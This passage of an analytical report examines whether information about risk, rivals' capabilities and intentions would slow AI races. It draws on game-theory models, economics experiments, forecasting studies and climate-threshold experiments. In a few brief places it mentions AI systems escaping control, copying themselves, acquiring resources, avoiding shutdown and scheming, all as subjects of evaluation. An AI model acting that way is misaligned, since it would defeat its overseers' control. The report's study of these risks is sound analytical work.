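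Evidence that either government has misread the other's intentions is mostly indirect. Ó hÉigeartaigh shows that claims that China is racing come largely from Americans, but he cannot establish what Xi has ordered in private. If China did have a secret programme, the American fear would be correct. There is equally little public evidence of how Chinese leaders interpret American intentions. They can hear Trump promise to win, so it is reasonable for them to fear the United States even if he mainly means to sell more American technology.

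It is even harder to establish whether anyone has overestimated the value of a lead. Trump has posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his policy of allowing advanced chips to be sold to the main competitor suggests he may not believe it literally. Since no state has yet won such a race, critics can show that his claim goes beyond the evidence, but not that it is false.

Official statements are least reliable when they support what a government already wants. A leading state has reason to call regulation a trap, while a state that is behind has reason to praise joint restraint. A Chinese offer to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, or an American offer to limit its own training runs if China accepted the same inspections, would be better evidence than another speech about human control. The published accounts of the September and November summits mention neither offer, so neither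 government has yet had to show whether it would accept binding limits.

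## Why do people with the same evidence disagree about the risk?

Amodei and Mowshowitz both follow AI research closely, yet they disagree about whether Anthropic's precautions are close to sufficient. Incentives can shape beliefs about risk, although the ignorance and incentive diagnoses treat the two as separate causes. Someone who profits from AI may think it safe partly because they profit. But an industry can also fill up with optimists without anyone deceiving themselves, and careful people can weigh the same evidence differently.

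### Believing what is comfortable

The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models how people working on a joint project can ignore bad news about its prospects that they have all seen. Someone who accepts the news stops investing in the project, while someone who explains it away carries on. Accepting the news leads to better decisions, but explaining it away lets people feel hope instead of dread until the outcome arrives.

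Whether people deny a risk depends partly on what their colleagues do. If a flawed project does more damage the longer people continue it, a person whose colleagues carry on faces a worse future than one whose colleagues stop. That makes the truth harder to face, so denial becomes more attractive and spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If the colleagues' misplaced optimism is helpful, as it often is in a sports team, the truth is easier to bear, and one person's denial makes the others less likely to deny the risk too.

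An example with invented numbers shows how this works in his formulas. Suppose the members of a project receive bad news about it. If everyone continues, the project is worth −2 to each member, whereas it would have been worth 1 after good news. A fifth of that value depends on the member's own work and the rest on everyone else's. The prior probability of good news was 80 per cent, continuing takes 0.05 in effort, and members care 30 per cent as much about their hopes and fears along the way as about the final result.

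| Colleagues' reaction | Outlook of a member who accepts the news | Outlook of a member who denies it | Comfort gained by denial | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They accept it and stop | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| They deny it and continue | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Denial leaves a member 0.45 worse off whether the others are realists or deniers, because the member wastes 0.05 in effort and does 0.4 of damage to their own interests. Among realists, the comfort of denial is worth less than that. Among deniers, a member who accepted the news would expect to lose 1.6 through other people's mistakes, and avoiding that thought is worth more than 0.45. The denier's outlook is only 0.4 because members know that they tend to explain away bad news, and so are only 80 per cent sure that the news was good. The same person with the same evidence therefore accepts bad news among realists but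 denies it among deniers.

According to Bénabou, enterprises are most vulnerable to denial when their technology is new and complex, usually profitable but with a small chance of disaster, and their people cannot easily leave. Beliefs also tend to spread from leaders to subordinates, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's delusions but do the manager little harm with their own. Bénabou was writing about banks and firms like Enron, but frontier AI developers fit the description well. Few of their leaders dismiss the danger altogether, but denial could take a more convenient form, the belief that their own company's precautions are good enough.

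The model is theoretical, but Bénabou cites evidence that insiders can sincerely believe what suits them. One study found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. People who knew that the market was about to crash would be unlikely to risk their own money this way. However, the managers may have differed from the other groups in other ways, such as how much they had to spend.

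In this model, sufficiently bad news can shock a group out of denial, but where people's fates are closely tied, worse news can drive a realistic group into denial. Since everyone has already seen the bad news, Bénabou recommends measures that make it harder to ignore later, such as protection for whistle-blowers and a free press. Organisations need to adopt them before denial sets in, because afterwards the whole group may prefer not to listen.

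### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comfortable belief by choosing not to check it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the baseline version, participants could see that A gave another person $1 and B gave that person $5, and 74 per cent of them gave up a dollar and chose B.

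In another version, the other person's payments might be reversed, so that A was better for both. Participants could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44 per cent chose without clicking. When A did harm the other person, only 37 per cent chose B. Among those who clicked and discovered the conflict, 75 per cent chose B, almost the same as in the baseline, though people who click may be more considerate to begin with. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves.

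Participants might have failed to click out of laziness, so Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, made finding out the other person's payments as easy as not finding out. Participants had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed those payments, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share who chose the generous option fell from 78 per cent in the baseline to 22 per cent, and 53 per cent preferred not to know the other person's payments. But the experiment had only 54 participants, and half of them only received money.

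Larger reviews confirm the pattern but find a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it, less than half the drop in the original experiment. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that 45 per cent of people avoided the information on average across 14 studies, but the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and some experiments in Norway and elsewhere found no effect.

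Much of this ignorance may have causes other than a search for excuses. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person, so choosers had no selfishness to hide. Many participants still did not look. Comparing the two versions in studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler estimated that a wish to protect one's image explained at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance. The rest could be due to inattention, confusion or a dislike of choosing between other people.

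This makes better information more promising, if people receive it without having to ask. In an experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look, and fewer still when they saw the information unless they declined it. An AI company's board might pay more attention to alarming test results if the safety team had to present them before every release. Vu suggests avoiding heavily moral language because it may make people defensive, but adds that researchers still need to test this.

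Participants in these experiments could gain only a dollar at a stranger's expense, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a company with billions at stake would behave. A company can also avoid knowledge more thoroughly than the participants could, by never running the test that might produce it. About a quarter of the people in the original baseline took the extra dollar even though they could see the harm. Information would not change their behaviour, just as it would not slow Dunmore, the invented company that leaves others to bear the harm.

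### Who goes ahead

An industry can behave recklessly even if none of its members deceives itself. Suppose five companies are each considering the same unsafe project, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013; final version 2016) shows that someone can take a harmful action even if everyone involved cares only about the common good, because the person who underestimates the harm most is the one who acts. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

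With better evidence, each company is less likely to make a mistake. The table shows the chance that at least one company goes ahead with an unsafe project.

| Chance that each company errs | 1 company | 5 companies | 10 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Real companies' mistakes are correlated, because the companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and may use the same safety tests. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that anyone went ahead would drop from 67 to 20 per cent. But in that 20 per cent of cases all five would go ahead, with none holding back to warn the others. With independent judgements, that would happen only about once in 3,000 cases.

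A company can reduce the curse by asking what the others think. Suppose it initially considers a project equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and its own test, which is right 80 per cent of the time, indicates that the project is safe. It should then be 80 per cent confident that the project is safe. If it learns that four other companies ran independent, equally reliable tests and all found the project unsafe, its confidence should fall to 1.5 per cent. If the four had all relied on one shared test, their findings would count as a single result, and its confidence should fall only to 50 per cent. Sharing results is therefore most valuable when companies have reached them independently. It also requires trust, because a company will ignore its rivals' warnings if it suspects them of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

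Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical online essay, objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. A rule that everyone must agree would also let one mistaken company block a safe project. If each of the five companies had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, at least one would veto it 67 per cent of the time. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistaken launch would do much more damage than a mistaken delay, and where people could reverse the delay but not the launch.

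People's estimates of the risk also affect whether they join the industry. Suppose ten equally well-informed engineers put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 per cent, and only those with estimates below 10 per cent would join an AI company. The average estimate is 14.4 per cent for the whole group but 3.8 per cent for the five who join. Their colleagues' agreement may then make them more confident. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that biased beliefs are much easier to maintain when all of one's peers share them. Bénabou describes a related economic model in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it.

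Some people do join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer, and the employees' open letter on pacing shows that concern is common inside the industry. But information alone may not correct the imbalance among staff. If alarming results persuade the most worried employees to resign, as Coxon did in September 2026, those who remain will be less worried on average than before. To correct it, companies would have to seek out the judgement of people who have left or who never wanted to join.

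### When argument does not settle the matter

The best evidence on how far information can narrow the disagreement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, it held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, debated threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

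In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The people concerned about the risk were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent many hours reading and debating each other's arguments, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

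| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The two groups' views barely converged, and many participants did not attribute their changes of view to the debate. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that neither a lack of information nor a lack of contact with other views could explain the gap. The institute also found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other.

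The two groups also disagreed little about the next few years. One of the most promising questions for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. The main differences concerned the longer term and went beyond AI. The concerned group expected AI systems to overtake people fairly soon and to be hard to control. The sceptics expected slower change, thought societies would adapt, and wanted very strong evidence before accepting such an extreme prediction.

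The sceptics look less complacent in the bottom row of the table, which covers a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, over a much longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale. Part of the dispute is therefore about *when* the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it in several centuries can agree that AI is dangerous and still see no reason to slow down now.

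The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so it cannot show how persuadable most executives or officials are. It also took place before the recent advances in AI. But the gap can survive new evidence even if both groups respond to it correctly. Suppose they see something that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the sceptics should move from 0.12 to 0.6 per cent and the concerned group from 20 to 56 per cent, which leaves them further apart in percentage points. To bring the sceptics to 10 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 92 times as likely in the dangerous world, and it would bring the concerned group to 96 per cent.

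### Do experts know the arguments?

Larger surveys also find wide disagreement. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and published the results in 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The later survey by Saeri and colleagues asked about catastrophes within five years, so its figures can't be used to check these.

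For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether they knew the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78 per cent of all the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

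These results suggest that some experts don't know the arguments and that explaining them might help. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so the concern may come first. Some experts may also know an argument without knowing its name. The adversarial collaboration does test whether learning the arguments changes people's minds, and its sceptics remained sceptical after studying them.

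### When is a low estimate a mistake?

The example of Aldgate, the invented company that underestimates the risk, depends on somebody knowing what level of risk the evidence supports. Nobody can check a risk estimate against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none on the scale in question. If serious people still hold estimates of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent after many hours of debate, an observer cannot call the lower one wrong just because it is low.

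The sceptics have good reasons for caution. Killing everyone is very difficult, and extinction would require several things to go wrong without people managing to intervene. Predictions of the end of the world have a poor record. The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts, and self-interest doesn't explain their views well, since most had no AI company to defend. Motives and selection can also bias the people who consider the danger serious. People who consider it negligible rarely make a career of studying it, and those who study it may want to believe that their work matters.

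But forecasters who do well on questions about the next year or two may not do as well on a technology with no precedent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress should have raised it, though the result doesn't refute the sceptics' view that extinction is unlikely.

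It is easier to show that someone reached a risk estimate badly than to show that the estimate is too high or too low. Whatever the true risk is, executives are making a mistake if they have never heard the main arguments, demand more proof from alarming tests than from reassuring ones, or predicted slow progress and kept the same estimate after being wrong. But an executive who has studied the arguments, said in advance what would change their mind and stuck to it may disagree without making these mistakes, and another briefing is unlikely to change their estimate.

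Even at their final risk estimate of 0.12 per cent, the sceptics might still have reason to hold back. In the simple two-player model, someone who thinks a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as winning is good should not build at that risk if their rival has stopped.

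## Would better information slow the race or speed it up?

Accurate information can slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether it concerns the danger, rivals' capabilities or rivals' intentions. A test result showing that an AI company's next model would probably escape control gives the company a reason to slow down. News that a rival is only two months behind gives it a reason to hurry. The company has less reason to hurry if inspectors confirm that the rival has slowed down and will stay slow as long as the company does.

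The best-known result on this subject is that information makes a race more dangerous. It concerns only capabilities.

### Knowing who is ahead

The result comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which *AI & Society* published in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works properly, so a winner with a safety level of 0.9 runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

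Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the safety level each team would choose as its best response to the others. The table applies their formulas to two invented races, each between two teams. In the formulas, n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the second team. Safety is capped at 1.

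| What each team knows | Safety level | Risk of disaster if e = 1 and µ = 2 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/e, for the leader | 42% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous. Suppose the leader in the third column's race has a capability of 1.8. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival is at 1.7, it also knows that the rival could win by setting its safety level just over 0.1 below the leader's. The rival would do so even at a high risk of disaster, because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1, so that the rival would need a safety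 level below zero to win. That cut raises the risk to 90 per cent. If the rival were at 0.5 instead, the leader could choose full safety and still win.

The same information can therefore raise the risk from 10 to 90 per cent or lower it to zero. Across all possible pairs of teams in this race, the increases outweigh the reductions. Total ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether skimping on safety would win it the race or only endanger a win it would have had anyway.

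In the last column, openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Enmity is lower there, so a team that can see it is behind has less reason to take desperate risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise teams to share what they know about capabilities where enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private elsewhere. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

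In every row of the table, each team knows exactly how its safety level affects the risk and how bad a disaster would be. The model therefore provides no evidence that learning about the danger makes a race worse, and its formulas suggest the opposite. Enmity (e) measures how bad losing is on a scale from success to disaster. If the teams in the third column discovered that a disaster was twice as far below success as they had thought, losing would be only halfway down the new scale, and e would drop from 1 to 0.5. The risk would fall from 33 to 19 per cent if each team knew only its own capability, and from 42 to 23 per cent if capabilities were public.

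The number of competitors can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the third column become 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

### When luck decides the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, the first state's chance of winning is

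exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning. The same lead gives it a 65 per cent chance if m is 6, and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50.

When capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety. Openness calms the race more when luck plays a large part in who wins, because even close rivals then gain little by cutting corners. They have a strong reason to cut corners when a tiny lead settles the race. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is below 6, and more dangerous above 6.

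The size of the danger above that point is less clear. If luck plays no part, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 per cent at these settings, whether or not the two states can see each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages or in a well-established field. Frontier AI has features of both. Companies build each model largely on the last, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under those conditions, public rankings look harmful in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. But nobody knows for certain what it would take to build superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger, since states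 that think a race is decisive will take more risks to win it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he did not prove it. The United States believed it was behind and rushed to catch up. By 1961, it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. However, by their own account, the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965.

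A wide gap doesn't always calm a race either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and companies. The facilitators often saw states that were behind start a conflict near the end of the game to stop an adversary from making its dominance and values permanent. This evidence comes only from a game, but Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't rule out such conflicts because it doesn't let a laggard attack.

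*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technology, likewise finds that the effect of a gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. If they are moderately hostile, the one behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related finding that a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's system can also cause harm, which raises the risk whatever the states know. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it spends less on safety. In the LessWrong essay's model, a dangerous second system was a reason to stay out of the race. The results differ because the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model cannot stay out and can only choose how carefully to compete.

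### Knowing what rivals will do

If two companies have agreed to go slowly, each has to worry that the other is secretly racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem in terms of how long a company could cheat before its rival noticed. Suppose the companies agree to develop AI at half speed, and a breach takes six months to discover. By then, the cheater has gained a three-month lead, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing too.

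Whether the agreement can last depends on both the delay in detecting cheating and the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is low enough, the companies can't sustain joint pacing no matter how quickly they detect cheating. If it is high enough, they can sustain it however long detection takes. In between, the agreement holds only if the delay is below a certain maximum. Information about a rival's conduct is most useful in this middle range, where faster inspections can make an unstable agreement stable.

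Even with better inspections, the companies might race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that joint racing is stable at every level of risk, as in a stag hunt, because neither company gains by slowing down alone. Better inspections make restraint possible, but someone still has to get both companies to slow down at the same time.

Knowing who is ahead could also help rivals negotiate an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* examines deals in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Negotiators would therefore need to know roughly how large the gap is, but publishing it without a deal could make close rivals less careful. A neutral inspector could reduce this problem by confirming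 that both sides are keeping to the agreed pace without telling either how good the other's models are.

### Learning that the danger is greater

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the common view that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would frighten everyone into cooperating. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, and a warning shot convinces the racers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. They still want to move first, because they would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it.

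The LessWrong essay's model shows why. With the payoffs used earlier and a risk of 20 per cent, a racer whose rival is certain to build gains 0.8 by joining the race. If it learns that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, its expected payoff falls by 1.8 whether it joins or stays out, so it still gains 0.8 by joining.

The warning can even speed up the race if each racer thinks its own system is safer. In the earlier example, each side put the risk at 5 per cent for its own system and 20 per cent for its rival's. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the benefit of joining the race from 1.55 to about 2.2, because each racer then has more reason to prevent its rival from finishing first. An executive who says responsible companies must stay ahead of careless ones may therefore respond to an accident by working faster.

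The pessimistic result depends on racers taking it for granted that the other side will continue. If the rival might hold back, the size of the harm matters. At a risk of 20 per cent, doubling the harm from a catastrophe cuts the confidence that a racer needs in its rival's restraint, before holding back itself, from 44 to 22 per cent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* itself allows that a warning shot would slow the race if it were severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

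Companies may also slow down in the hope of learning more. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms that decide when to release AI systems without being sure the systems are safe. Some firms wait to see what happens to their rivals' products. But if moving first brings a big advantage, firms release too early, and the more similar their technologies are, the more likely this is. Waiting also helps only with problems that others can survive and learn from.

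### Warnings that look like tricks

The discussion so far assumes that the racers believe what they learn about the danger. In practice, much of the evidence comes from competitors, who are suspected of exaggerating because they gain if others slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a race between two AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

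The paper calls its first result a "hysteresis trap". Because each laboratory is afraid of losing its place in the race, it waits for too high a level of risk before it acts, and even a compelling warning fails to start joint safety work. The second result is that a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can destroy trust in the evidence the two laboratories share.

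Suspicion weakens a warning even when the warning is true. For example, suppose that laboratory B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is about to become dangerous, and that laboratory A's tests are always accurate. If B trusts A completely, a warning from A should make B certain of the danger. If B thinks A would issue the same warning half the time even when the tests found nothing, B's estimate should rise only to 33 per cent. If B thinks A would issue the warning whatever the tests found, its estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

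The paper's remedy requires rivals to be nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. If B could catch nine out of ten false warnings by running the tests on its own models, a warning that passed this check should raise B's estimate to 83 per cent. A would also have less reason to exaggerate. The paper includes a simple procedure for scoring early warnings. The procedure is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

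This remedy is hard to reconcile with the results on capabilities. A laboratory far behind its rival may have no AI model on which to reproduce an alarming result, so it has to take the warning on trust. A laboratory almost level with its rival can check the warning, but it is also the competitor most likely to provoke corner-cutting, according to Armstrong and colleagues' model. An outside evaluator that both laboratories trusted, with access to both their AI models, could check a warning without revealing who was ahead.

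### Knowing exactly where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments on climate tipping points provide some of the best evidence about how precise a warning needs to be. A tipping point is a level of warming or emissions beyond which damage suddenly becomes catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), separated uncertainty about the damage from uncertainty about the tipping point. Groups that did not know how bad the catastrophe would be cooperated about as well as groups that did, but cooperation collapsed when groups did not know where the tipping point was.

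The follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate, using 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

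In one version, the players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computer picked the threshold at random from a range centred on 150.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
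| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups with a threshold between 145 and 155 still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. With the widest range, only one group reduced the probability of catastrophe at all, by 7 per cent.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted the sharp drop between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the extra chip is worth only €0.75. The break-even width is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The players are in a stag hunt if the range is narrower than that and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

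Players in every version knew that a catastrophe was possible and how much they would lose, so further general warnings would not have helped. The last column also suggests that statements of intent are more believable when keeping them is in the speaker's interest. Players kept their pledges in that case, and mostly broke them when the threshold was very uncertain.

A real warning would probably arrive after people had made some of their choices. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 participants in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could pay up to $40 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

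After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range did not help. The narrower range increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that groups may need other help as well. In an earlier experiment they describe, groups did much better when players could make pledges during the game, because rich players could signal that they would make up for poor players having less money.

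### Could anyone know the AI risk that precisely?

Even for the climate, Barrett doubts that scientists can locate the threshold precisely enough. According to Climate Central, he said uncertainty about it would have to fall to nearly zero and never could, because too much about abrupt climate change is inherently unknown. He and Dannenberg add that early warnings may come too late or be false alarms.

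A dangerous threshold is harder to locate for AI than for the climate in at least one respect. Climate scientists can relate a threshold to total emissions, measured in tonnes. Nobody has a similar scale for AI, and the dangerous level would move as safety methods improved or as more people gained access to a model. Players in the climate experiments knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates still disagreed about the risk by a factor of more than 100 after many hours of argument.

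Evaluators can more easily answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular model breaks out of a particular sandbox or whether people can still follow its reasoning. A test like this could find the point at which one safeguard fails, but a model that passed might still be unsafe in other ways.

How precisely AI developers need to know the risk depends on what they are deciding. To decide whether to build a system at all, they need to know only whether the risk is high enough to make restraint worthwhile, and even widely different estimates may all be above that threshold.

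Pacing looks more like the climate game, because each company has to decide how much safety work to do. Suppose that every month of work by any company counts towards a shared total, and that a company loses 20 units for each month it works and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If the companies need somewhere between 12 and 24 months in total, each extra month in that range lowers the risk by about 8 percentage points. That is worth only 8 units to the company that does the work, less than the 20 it loses, so it would rather leave the work to others. If the companies knew that they needed between 17 and 19 months, each extra month in that range would be worth 50 units, and a company would do the work as long as the others did their share.

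Without such precision, companies would need another reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For AI, governments could set a capability limit and punish companies that crossed it without adequate safeguards. The limit would not have to match the true danger point exactly, because companies would still know what triggered the penalty.

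The following table lists the effect of each kind of information and the assumption behind it.

| Kind of information | Source | Effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues | Raises the risk between bitter rivals when capability matters a lot; can be safer than private knowledge when both matter less | The highest score always wins, and only the winner's system is dangerous |
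| Rivals' capabilities | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lowers the risk when luck matters a lot; can raise it when a small lead is decisive | States cannot leave the race, attack or make an agreement |
| Rivals' conduct | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Can sustain joint pacing if companies detect cheating quickly enough | The risk is neither too low for pacing to last nor so high that detection speed is irrelevant |
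| How bad a catastrophe would be | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Changes little; speeds up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer | The winner takes almost everything, and the payoffs stay the same |
| A rival's warning | *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | May fail to start joint safety work | The rival suspects exaggeration and cannot check the evidence |
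| Where the catastrophic threshold lies | Barrett and Dannenberg | Often makes cooperation succeed, but only if the range is narrow | Everyone's contributions add up, and everyone knows the odds and the losses |
| A warning that narrows the range midway | Hurlstone and colleagues | Helps if it narrows the range enough, though not reliably | Players believe the warning and still have time to act |

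## Has new knowledge slowed dangerous competition before?

The models and experiments on information change one belief at a time. Outside these studies, people learn about a danger or a rival during wars, elections and sales drives, so the effect of the news is harder to isolate. Five cases still allow a rough comparison of what people learned, what they stood to gain or lose, and what they did next.

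### The Manhattan Project

The United States and Britain set out to build an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew as much as he did. At about the same time, the Germans were concluding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

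By the end of 1943, British intelligence correctly believed that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some reports still suggested otherwise. His caution was partly reasonable, since failing to find a secret project does not prove that there isn't one. But hardly any report from outside Germany could have met his standard of proof.

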